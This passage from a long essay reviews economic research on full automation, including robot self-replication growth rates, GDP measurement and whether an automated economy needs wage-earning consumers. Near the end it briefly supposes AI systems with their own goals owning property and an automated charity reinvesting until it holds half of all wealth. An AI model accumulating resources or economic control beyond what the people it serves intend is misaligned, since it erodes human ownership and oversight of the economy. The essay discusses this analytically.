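| Assembly | Wind coils and insert magnets | Connecting awkward cables, restarting stopped lines |
| Transport | Lift containers; steer ships on open water | Driving most lorries, securing loads, repairs at sea |
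| Installation | Test the motor electronically | Reaching into the robot, fitting the motor, routing cables |

Nearly everything in the last column is irregular physical work, often repair. The six stages belong to different industries, but machines lack largely the same abilities at each. A robot that could handle unfamiliar objects and repair unfamiliar machines could therefore replace people at all six stages within a fairly short time. Until then, better office software will remove planners and clerks from this chain but leave most of the jobs in the table.

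### What the economy shows so far

Employment data show some effect of AI on young people but little on workers as a whole. "No Widespread Displacement..." (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total employment.

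This pattern fits the test results. Employers often give beginners small, well-defined tasks, which AI does best, and leave the judgement and checking to experienced staff. Other explanations are possible, since firms that expect a weak economy also tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

AI also creates some work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours, although both companies benefit from that conclusion. In physical work, Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean "less work for many drivers over the long run", according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026).

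The effect on output is also small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Most of what AI has added to output so far therefore comes from building and financing the machines rather than from the work they do.

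These figures are good evidence that AI has not already replaced large numbers of workers, but they can't show whether it eventually will. They reflect the models firms had adopted by then, which were often older than the best available. Growth could also look ordinary for decades either way, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation.

Most importantly, the data come from workplaces where people correct the machines' mistakes. A mine or factory that ran for several years with nobody on site, on call or supervising remotely would be much better evidence, especially if its machines also did the repairs.

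## How fast could an automated economy build more of itself?

If machines could do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction, the number of workers would no longer limit an economy's output. Growth would depend on how quickly factories, power plants and robots could produce more of themselves. Estimates based on today's industry suggest that such an economy could double every one to three years once it had enough of the right equipment. These estimates assume that machines that can do all the work already exist.

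### An economy of steel and robots

Suppose an economy makes only steel and robots. Building a robot takes one tonne of steel and one robot-year, the work of one robot for a year. Making a tonne of steel takes half a robot-year. A tenth of the robots wear out each year.

Each new robot therefore takes 1.5 robot-years. If there are 150 robots, 50 of them can make 100 tonnes of steel a year while the other 100 turn it into 100 new robots. Fifteen wear out each year, so the stock grows at a rate of 85 robots a year, or 57%. New robots start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in 1.2 years.

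Growth is slower if the two industries are the wrong size. With 75 robots in each, the steelmakers produce 150 tonnes, but the builders can use only 75. Half the steel is wasted, and growth falls to 40% a year.

Two equations give the best result directly. Let s be the tonnes of steel made each year, n the number of new robots and g the growth rate:

s = n

n = (0.1 + g) × (0.5s + n)

The first equation means that every tonne of steel goes into a robot. In the second, 0.5s + n is the number of robots at work. New robots must replace the tenth that wear out and enlarge the stock by g. Substituting n for s gives 1 = 1.5 × (0.1 + g), so g is 0.57.

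The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate an economy's maximum growth rate for any number of goods. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which a set of production processes can expand when all output left after replacing used inputs and worn equipment goes into new capacity. All industries grow at this same rate, so their relative sizes don't change.

People usually want to consume some of what the economy produces. If half the new robots go to households to cook and clean, only 50 join industry each year, and 15 of those replace worn-out ones. Growth falls to 23% a year, and doubling takes about three years. Halving investment more than halves growth because the same number of robots still need replacing each year.

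### Binder's calculation

Modelling a real economy requires one such equation for each of hundreds of goods. Economists can build these equations from input–output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, would include the electricity, ore and machining it uses. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of per cent. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could mobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

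*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the first part of a series, applies von Neumann's method to 398 sectors of the US economy. It uses input–output data from 2017 and other official figures on how much equipment and how many buildings each sector has, how fast they wear out, and how many hours a week plants run. It assumes that every sector keeps its existing methods, except that robots and computers replace the workers.

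Binder assumed that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000, since it needs parts similar to a car's. If it works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

For computing, the calculation assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second. On that assumption, a server with eight of today's AI chips could replace about 130 workers, partly because people work only about 2,000 hours a year. The server would cost $425,000, including its share of the data centre. If each worker cost $70,000 a year, it would pay for itself in under three weeks.

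The table gives the resulting growth rates, and each row adds one more obstacle to those above it. At a rate of 0.79 a year, the economy doubles in about 10.5 months.

| | Current working hours | Round the clock, with maintenance | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
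| New buildings take six months to come into use, equipment one month | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the second and third columns, because robots don't need to sleep but machines still need to cool down and cutting tools still need replacing. In the bottom row, that implies doubling every 1.2 to 2.2 years. If factories kept today's hours, doubling would take three years, which is about 26% growth a year, slightly below the usual threshold for explosive growth.

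Replacing workers makes little difference to growth in this table because robots and computers are a small part of the equipment an economy needs. If both cost ten times as much, however, the rate of 0.79 would fall by about two fifths, to 0.46, although Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase would not matter much.

Computing could cost far more than that. Restrepo gives a range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second for the brain, and Binder uses the low end. At the high end, replacing one worker would take about $3.3 million of servers at today's prices, and growth would be much slower. Binder reasonably replies that the cost of any given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. The fast rates may therefore start a few years after machines can first do the work.

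An economy growing at the maximum rate would mostly make the things needed to make more things. Construction would make up 19.5% of its output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery 17.1%, compared with 1.1%. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because prices would change a lot, but the shift toward construction and machinery is clear.

### Delays, ore and energy

A new factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and the faster the economy would otherwise grow, the more this delay slows it. In the steel and robot economy, a two-year wait before each new robot starts work would cut growth from 57% to 28% a year. In Binder's calculation, delays of two years for buildings and about five weeks for equipment reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.48.

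The delay that matters for growth is the average time materials wait before the factory opens, which is about half the construction time because builders add them gradually. Most factories take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish most large buildings in three to six months.

The supply of most metals would not slow growth much. Miners have used up many of the best copper deposits, so the average copper content of the ore they dig has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Since nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the world's equipment would take roughly as much copper as has been mined so far, and it would come from poorer ore. Binder estimates that copper mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne if the economy were five times its current size. Aluminium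 could replace copper in most wiring, and iron, the most important metal for this kind of growth, is plentiful. In total, poorer ores reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Oil is a much tighter limit. Today's methods could recover about 1,500 billion more barrels. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them, while a fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas would last much longer and coal longer still, but burning that much of either would do enormous damage to the climate.

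An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar and nuclear plants need more equipment to produce the same energy. At the costs expected for 2030, the maximum growth rate is 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar power with four hours of battery storage, before accounting for delays and consumption. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, which allows for only a doubling of the equipment needed for mining and fuel. The solar figure is too high for a grid that runs only on solar, since four hours of storage won't last through a night.

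### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has plenty of shops, houses and hospitals but too few steelworks and machine-tool factories, so Binder also modelled the transition, using a simpler set of 71 sectors. In the basic version, people keep consuming as much as they do now, and all additional output goes into growth.

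Energy output is the best single measure of progress in this model because every industry needs energy and power plants take a lot of equipment to build. The table shows how many years after full automation energy output reaches each level.

| Energy output | Current working hours | Round the clock, with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

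The first doubling is the slowest because the economy initially has to build up its machinery and metal industries. If new capital takes half a year to come into use and half of all output goes to consumption, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with round-the-clock work, and the second takes another 2.3 years.

The transition could begin with a small investment. In a simpler calculation, an automated sector that receives 13% of national output each year doubles total output in about five years. With only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. The difference is only about seven years because the sector's own growth soon matters far more than outside investment.

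Real investors would probably build more slowly than the planner in the model, who knows years in advance which industries to expand and has robots that work well from the first day. In practice, firms would compete for the same scarce machine tools. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first and thinks more people might even take factory jobs during the boom.

### Two other ways to estimate it

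A year earlier, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* and also concluded that the number of robots could initially double in about a year. Their first method starts from US manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment each year and so would take about two years to reproduce them. They shortened this estimate because AI would probably run factories better.

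Their second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year. The robot could pay for itself in five months, but making more robots also requires building more factories. Including those factories raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering lowers it to about one year.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method, and Arnscheidt also worked on the project that led to Binder's series, so the two estimates are not fully independent. The second method gives a range so wide that many different estimates would fall within it.

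Davidson and Hadshar also considered how growth might speed up, and thought the number of robots would double one to five times before robots became twice as easy to build. Suppose it takes three doublings. If the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, then three months each, and so on, the total time approaches six years. A physical limit would have to stop the acceleration before then. They looked to biology for a limit and found that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Flies show that such fast copying is physically possible, but they contain no steel or computer chips, so they are weak evidence about factories.

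*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, beginning with the robots that companies make today. It estimates that they made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The tightest limit on making more is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Existing factories make enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, but only if no one else buys any.

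Denain and Rivière then imagined that demand for robots soared suddenly at the end of 2027. They considered it clearly achievable to be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausible to be making 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. China could build such factories in six to nine months, but most Western countries would need two years or more.

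The Second World War shows how fast production can grow. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the war effort and 2.8-fold a year during it. But synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a full industry, even with huge government spending.

These numbers are roughly consistent with Binder's estimate of tens of millions of robots within a few years of full automation. Denain and Rivière assumed that human engineers and workers would run the factories, so their estimates cover the period before robots build robots in large numbers. They also identified a possible obstacle that Binder's tables can't show, a shortage of precision gears. These gears are such a tiny part of the machinery sector that a shortage would not appear in the data until it had already stopped production.

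### Where the calculation could be wrong

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces several forecasts of explosive growth to models in which output rises in proportion to capital, however much capital there is. In Binder's tables, too, twice as many steel mills make twice as much steel. That assumption is fair for steel mills but less obviously so for products that only a few firms know how to make.

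Advanced computer chips are the most important example. Making them requires extremely precise lithography machines, which print circuits with ultraviolet light and depend on long chains of specialist suppliers. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only 0.5% of output, so it could afford to spend far more on chips. But extra spending might speed up production only slightly. If doubling the number of lithography machines takes three years, paying twice as much might cut that to two and a half. Factories could use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make, though each robot would then need more of them. Chips could well delay the economy's first few doublings, even if they don't limit growth later.

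Land matters less at first. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would be enough to increase energy use 100-fold. That figure counts all the sunlight as usable energy, but solar panels waste most of it. At about 40 watts of electricity per square metre, averaged over day and night, the panels would cover roughly 30% of all land. People would object to losing farms and forests long before then. Still, a 100-fold increase takes between six and seven doublings, so land wouldn't prevent the first few.

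Permits could delay those first few doublings. Governments often take years to approve a mine or a power line, and Binder's construction times don't include that wait. Binder argues that regulation could slow an industrial explosion but probably not stop it, because any country that allowed it would become much richer than those that didn't. This argument is persuasive for a large country like the United States or China. A small country that welcomed robot factories would still need chips, machine tools and ore from abroad, and the countries that supply them could refuse to sell.

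#### Production methods from 2017

The estimate is probably too low because it uses the methods of 2017. Binder notes that companies designed those methods around human workers and their wages. A mine without people would not need offices, canteens or drivers' cabs. Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would also make sense, because when the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years does nearly all its work after it has become an insignificant part of the economy.

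For decades, US factories replaced workers with expensive machinery. They now need more capital for each unit of output, so the maximum growth rate calculated from US tables has more than halved since 1947. If robot labour is cheap, some older methods also become attractive again, such as running a steel mill with many workers and few machines. Later calculations in the series combine several changes of this kind and give a maximum rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months, before consumption.

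That range is much less certain than the original. It mixes methods from different decades, which no one has combined in practice, and relies on guesses about how cheaply engineers could build short-lived machines.

The series also estimates how fast energy production alone could grow with better technology. No energy system can double much faster than it produces the energy used to build it. A minimal system with thin panels designed to last only one year could produce that much energy in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. With factories and delays included, it could double in between ten days and a month. This is an estimate of what physics might allow rather than a forecast, because nobody has made the required panels on a large scale, and a whole economy also needs chips and robots, which have much longer supply chains.

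#### Machines that can already do everything

The largest uncertainty is whether machines will be able to do all the work, including repairs and the awkward jobs that people still do at every stage of making a motor. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and accepts that they may be right. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview about the series, commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because better data on steel production can't be used to predict when a robot will be able to fix a steel mill.

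Input–output tables can, however, show how close an industry is to running without people. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Philip Trammell illustrates this with a cup of coffee. Of the $5 a customer pays, perhaps $1 goes to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity. Those suppliers in turn pay their own workers, owners and suppliers. Tracing every dollar back through the supply chain shows how much of the price eventually pays for human work and how much goes to the owners of capital.

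If all of a product's price went to capital, machines could keep making it with no human labor. Trammell found that about half the price of computer chips goes to capital, and that this share has hardly changed over time. The chip figures come out only every five years, so they can't show AI's recent effects, but they do show that decades of automation had not brought one of the most advanced industries noticeably closer to running without people.

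### Why GDP might grow much more slowly

Real GDP, the standard measure of an economy's output after inflation, might not double every year even if physical output did. This is because of cost disease, the shift of spending towards whatever is hardest to improve. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on GDP growth* explains that statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending, so a good counts for less as its share falls.

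*On Not Feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Ben Jones on automation in farming. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois used a single machine to harvest 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent.

The same could happen to factory goods. In the example below, people initially spend 30% of their money on physical goods and the rest on services from other people, such as childcare and live music. The quantity of goods doubles every year, while services grow by 1%. Goods become so cheap that spending on them falls by a fifth each year relative to spending on services.

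| Year | Quantity of goods | Share of spending on goods | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 31% |
| 5 | 32 | 12% | 13% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| 20 | About 1 million | 0.5% | 1.5% |

By year 20, people have a million times as many goods, and GDP is growing more slowly than it does today. The numbers would be very different if people kept finding new goods they wanted, because goods would then keep a larger share of spending.

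New products cause another problem, because their effect on GDP depends on the price at which they first appear. *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* describes a hypothetical pill that makes people live longer. The pill adds a lot to GDP if it starts out very expensive and slowly becomes cheap, but if it is cheap from the start, it adds little and might shrink GDP by putting hospitals out of business, although people are better off.

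AI itself may already be an example of such rapid growth. Import AI quotes an estimate that the US AI economy was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. A passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) explains that little of this growth appears in GDP because the price of any given level of AI ability is falling almost as fast as output rises. The 2,600% figure depends heavily on how one measures the quality of an AI model, so it isn't comparable with growth in steel production.

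Trammell goes further and argues that real GDP isn't really a quantity. In the Epoch AI interview, he describes two countries that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025 but invent things in a different order in between. Official statistics could show very different total growth for each. Binder counts physical output instead of GDP because an industrial explosion would completely change the prices needed to calculate GDP. Tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours are also a better guide to military power, or to how many houses a country could build.

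GDP could still grow quickly during an industrial explosion, because it includes investment as well as consumption. If an economy spends most of its money on new factories and robots, they have a large weight in GDP, and their rapid growth counts almost in full. Measured growth would fall towards the growth rate of services only when investors stopped wanting so many more machines.

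## Who would buy the output and pay for the investment?

If the number of factories doubled every year or two, someone would have to buy their output and pay to build more. Wages now fund most household purchases, and part of workers' savings funds new equipment. An economy could do without wages if the owners of machines spent or invested everything they received, but nothing guarantees that they would.

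### The case that output needs workers' wages

People who lose their wages buy less, so firms sell less and have less reason to produce. If nobody earned wages, the argument goes, an automated economy would have almost no customers for its goods. Mao, in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, recalls the union leader Walter Reuther's quip to Henry Ford that robots do not buy cars.

The best-known recent version is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an imaginary memo from June 2028. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Companies have replaced staff with AI, the former staff spend less, and the companies that sell to them protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more jobs. The memo calls the machines' output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never reaches households.

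CitriniResearch presents this as a scenario, not a prediction. *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* objects that the scenario has no explicit macroeconomic model, so readers can't tell why the economy crashes. In the scenario, technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres. That money does circulate, as income for builders, chipmakers and their shareholders.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why firms might keep replacing workers with AI even if they saw the problem coming. Suppose an industry has ten similar firms, and each can replace a worker who costs $100 a day with AI that costs $80. New work or benefits make up $30 of the lost wage, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each replacement then cuts the industry's sales by $35 a day.

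A firm that replaces a worker saves $20 but bears only $3.50 of the $35 in lost sales, because the loss is spread across ten firms, so it gains $16.50. If all ten firms do the same, each saves $20 but loses $35, which leaves it $15 worse off than if none had automated. A firm that holds back alone gives up its own saving and still loses sales when the others cut jobs. A monopolist would bear the whole $35 loss, so it would keep the worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on each automated task could correct the incentive, whereas a basic income would help people without changing it.

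This is a good argument that competing firms may automate too much, but it doesn't show that output would collapse. In the basic model, each firm produces the same amount however much it automates, and prices fall until everything is sold, so the damage is to profits and wages. The basic model also covers only one industry and assumes that owners buy nothing from it. If owners spend some of their profits there, the problem becomes smaller but doesn't disappear.

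### Spending without wages

Leaving out government and foreign trade, everything an economy produces goes to consumption or investment. *Modern Monetary Circuit Theory, Stability of Interconnected Banking Network* (2015) divides consumption between workers and owners:

output = workers' consumption + owners' consumption + investment

It also follows the economist Michał Kalecki in assuming that workers spend all they earn. Subtracting wages from both sides then gives

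profits = owners' consumption + investment

Wages cancel out of total profits because firms as a group get back from workers exactly what they pay them. A single firm can profit by selling to another firm's workers, but firms as a group can't profit from sales to workers.

Suppose output is $100, workers earn and spend $60, and owners consume $20 and invest $20, so profits are $40. If wages fall to zero and owners raise their consumption and investment to $100 in total, firms still sell everything, and profits rise to $100. If owners keep consuming $20 and investing $20, firms sell only $40 of goods. An economy without wages can therefore sell all its output, but the accounts balance in both cases, so we can't infer from them whether owners will spend enough to buy it.

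Say's law, the older argument that supply creates its own demand, has the same gap. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff gives the example of Joe, who makes shoes and so has the means to buy Sally's pizza. But if neither is sure that the other will trade, both may pick berries instead of making shoes and pizza.

#### Firms that sell only to firms

The steel and robot economy in the previous section, which grew by 57% a year, shows how firms could profit without any consumers. It has 150 robots, which make 100 tonnes of steel and 100 new robots a year. In this example, a tonne of steel costs $1,000, a new robot costs $3,000, and hiring a robot costs $2,000 a year.

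| | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Steelmakers | $100,000 to hire 50 robots | $100,000 for 100 tonnes of steel |
| Robot builders | $200,000 to hire 100 robots, $100,000 for steel | $300,000 for 100 robots |
| Owners of robots | $300,000 for 100 new robots | $300,000 in hire |

Every firm covers its costs, and every product has a buyer. Fifteen of the new robots replace worn-out ones. The other 85 are worth $255,000, a return of 57% on a stock worth $450,000, so the rate of profit equals the rate of growth. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the general case, a closed system in which goods can be produced only from one another. In the conference slides *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) likewise describes a working economy in which "machines produce solely for machines" and calls it a fallacy that people are necessary to provide demand.

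Real investment booms have always ended, however. Mao cites the United States, the Soviet Union and China, which all grew quickly for a time through investment and government spending. Mao argues that investment stops when it no longer earns a return, whereas the usual explanation is that consumption failed to keep up. Mao suggests that in the past, new products raised productivity mostly by making people more capable. Cars, for example, made workers and managers more mobile. If AI could invent things and spread the benefits from one industry to another, firms could keep finding profitable investments while trading mainly with each other. One sign of this change would be that household spending fell as a share of output while output grew fast and unemployment was high.

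Mao is right that returns matter more than who the buyer is. A robot that helps make more robots can earn back its cost without any sales to households, whereas a house doesn't help build the next house. But official statistics may not distinguish between these two kinds of investment for years. Rajgopal points out in *The $660 Billion Disconnect Between Corporate Accounting and GDP* that GDP counts spending on AI as growth whether or not it ever earns a return, and compares this with the US housing boom of 2002–2006.

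### The ascended economy

An economy that served nobody would be pointless from a human point of view, even if its accounts balanced. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander partly inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, describes how such an economy might develop.

Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but everybody involved wants something else. The inventor believes that technology can improve people's lives. The workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to football practice.

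The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that designs batteries, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software that runs businesses. Each change makes it more profitable. Later, an algorithm-run investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between factories. Nobody connected with the company wants a yacht, a pension or a trip to football practice any more. If the same happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run companies, which would sell to one another. They could open mines, build railways and even settle other planets, and economic growth would look much as it does today.

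Alexander reduces the idea to two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts either money or the other's product, if it is cheap enough. They could keep trading and expanding even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander then argues against his own story. The earliest companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to companies that sold to people, and so on, so every company exists because somebody wanted something, directly or indirectly. A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop but would have no reason to. Ownership also traces back to people, because people must have invested in the earliest company, even if companies now own other companies. He concludes that a loop without people could start only by accident, and he doesn't expect the future to look like the story.

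This reply explains why people would set up companies but not why the companies would keep serving them. A company can go on following instructions after its founder dies, and a buyer's wants may change without anyone reprogramming the supplier. Attentive owners could demand dividends or close the company, so the reply depends on people keeping both ownership and control.

#### How such a loop might start

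Accidents are possible but would probably stay small. Alexander mentions two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million. That loop raised a price without building anything, whereas a loop of mines and factories would need land, permits and credit, any of which people could refuse. He also worries about long chains of companies in which each company serves the one before it slightly badly. If every link kept 99% of the original purpose, only 37% would remain after a hundred links. But firms at the end of such a chain would waste resources, and competitors closer to real customers could usually outcompete them.

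Rivalry between states seems a more likely cause. A government that fears its neighbour may tax its economy heavily to pay for steel, robots and weapons, which gives the neighbour a reason to do the same. Mao thinks that countries refusing to adopt more productive AI would fall behind, even if most people wanted to stop. Leaders in such a race would still want security or power, so Alexander's argument would technically hold, but ordinary people might consume a tiny and shrinking share of the economy's output.

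AI systems with goals of their own could also supply demand. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that if AIs could own property and decide what to buy, world output would reflect their preferences as well as people's. For example, a system that aimed to prove theorems would buy computers and electricity, and a chip factory could sell to it as readily as to a person.

Alexander considers a mild case, in which a philanthropist leaves money to an automated charity that supports mathematics. He expects the economy to keep serving mostly people because the charity would hold perhaps 0.1% of the wealth. But if the charity reinvested everything and its wealth grew by 20% a year, while everyone else consumed part of their income and their wealth grew by 10% a year, the charity would own half of all wealth after about 80 years.

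#### People as the last buyers

*The Autofac Era*, a forum post, predicts that people will remain the final buyers even after AI does nearly all work. It argues that AI tools want nothing, not even to stay switched on, so automated production makes sense only if people want the products. The post gives a 70% chance that developers will fail to build AI with its own motivations within five years. It also predicts that governments will pay everyone a basic income, partly because the economy would otherwise run out of customers.

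The point about motivation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the economy needs many customers. A commenter replies that rich people who keep their money will invest it or spend it on palaces and rockets instead of the cars and houses that poorer people would have bought. Another says that powerful groups could keep the economy growing through an arms race. The author answers that a few people at the top would soon have every comfort, after which growth would stall or depend on a bubble. Commenters point out that people also compete for status, which has no obvious upper limit.

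People would probably remain buyers in a world of AI tools because they would still own things and want things. This would protect them less than being necessary would. A government might pay a basic income because voters insisted on it or because it feared unrest, but it wouldn't have to do so to keep factories running.

### Could output fall because owners have enough?

The demand objection is strongest when owners neither spend nor invest. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. The owners provide nets and ladders, and the workers spend all their wages on food. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more.

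When somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, the workers all move to the coconut groves. Fish gets cheaper, output rises, and the workers may be better off. Then somebody invents a machine that harvests coconuts. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200. If each worker used to eat ten items a day, output falls from 1,200 to 200 even though the island has better technology than ever.

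Imas also gives an example with less extreme behaviour. Workers spend 90 cents of every extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. Workers get 60% of income at first, so the two groups together spend 62 cents of each extra dollar of total income. They also buy $38 of goods regardless of income. An economy with $100 of output then has $62 + $38 = $100 of spending, so firms sell everything.

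AI now cuts workers' share of income to 5%, which lowers average spending from an extra dollar to 23.5 cents. Prices drop by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so the purchases that don't depend on income rise only to $40. Output settles at

40/(1 − 0.235) = 52

It has almost halved. Output would have stayed at 100 only if cheaper goods had raised those purchases to $76.50, about twice their original level.

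The result depends on what happens to the money owners don't spend. In this version it disappears from the economy, because Imas sets investment to zero. Normally, when people want to save more, interest rates fall and firms borrow more to invest. Imas therefore adds investment to the model and finds that a slump can still happen if interest rates can't fall far enough. Investment starts at 15% of output and would have to rise above 50% to replace the lost consumption. If it doesn't, output falls to about 37, because firms with weak sales invest less and the stock of machines shrinks too.

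An industrial explosion would require investing more than half of output, which would be extraordinary today. If robots paid for themselves within weeks, as Binder calculates, owners would have little reason to leave their money uninvested. A severe slump would therefore require machines to be good enough to replace nearly all workers while building more of them was unprofitable. That could happen for a few years if AI took over office work while robots, power plants and chips remained hard to build.

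Imas reaches a similar conclusion, that AI probably won't shrink the economy but weak demand may hold growth back. Labour's share of income would have to fall very far before the economy shrank, and people have so far kept finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments could also give people money to spend, and would come under heavy pressure to do so. I find a temporary slump credible, particularly if many people lost their jobs at once, but a permanent one much less so.

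### Can automation pay for itself?

Automation could also leave an economy with too little saving, the opposite of the problem on Imas's island. *Robots Are Us*, by Kotlikoff and three colleagues, models people who work and save when young and spend their savings when old. In the model, better software raises programmers' wages at first. But old programs keep working, so programmers later compete with code written by people who have since retired or died. Wages then fall, young people save less, and the economy can't replace its equipment.

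In one simulation that Imas reports, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it began, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Kotlikoff adds that most economists avoid the decline by assuming that families live for ever or leave enough to their children. The decline also depends on older people spending their wealth. If the owners of AI companies reinvested most of their profits instead, the shortage of saving might never appear.

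#### The condition for breakaway

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when machines could pay for further automation without any saving from wages. They distinguish ordinary capital, such as buildings and equipment, from artificial labour, meaning AI and robots that work as people do but that investors can build and own. Automation breakaway happens when

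saving from machine income ≥ upkeep + cost of automating more tasks

Machine income here includes the earnings of ordinary capital and artificial labour. Upkeep covers worn-out equipment, robots and software. The cost of automating each additional task rises as fewer tasks remain, because a given investment automates a fixed fraction of those remaining.

Before breakaway, workers' savings fund part of the investment in automation, but automation reduces the wages those savings come from. An economy that automates quickly can therefore run short of money for further automation.

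A simple version of their production function is

output = √K × [(1 − b) × √L + b × √M]

where K is ordinary capital, L is human labour, M is artificial labour, and b is the share of tasks that machines do. Half of output goes to the owners of ordinary capital. The other half goes to workers and to the owners of artificial labour, in proportion to the two terms in the brackets. Let K and L be 100 and M be 64. Owners save 40% of machine income, upkeep costs 18 a year, and automating the next slice of tasks costs 3/(1 − b).

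| Tasks automated | Output | Wages | Machine income | Saving from machine income | Investment needed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| 25% | 95 | 37.5 | 57.5 | 23 | 22 | +1 |
| 50% | 90 | 25 | 65 | 26 | 24 | +2 |
| 75% | 85 | 12.5 | 72.5 | 29 | 30 | −1 |

At the start, machine income doesn't yield quite enough saving, so workers must save at least 1. If they save a tenth of their wages, they provide 5. Breakaway begins when machines do about 12% of tasks. It ends at about 72%, because the remaining tasks are by then so expensive to automate. Edhan and Hellman allow for automation slowing near the end, which would keep this cost down.

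Output falls throughout the table because there is less artificial labour than human labour, and automation moves tasks from the larger workforce to the smaller one. Breakaway persists anyway because wages fall faster than output and machine owners receive the difference. As automation rises from 25% to 50%, output falls by 5, but machine income rises by 7.5. Saving from that income rises by 3, which is more than the extra cost of 2.

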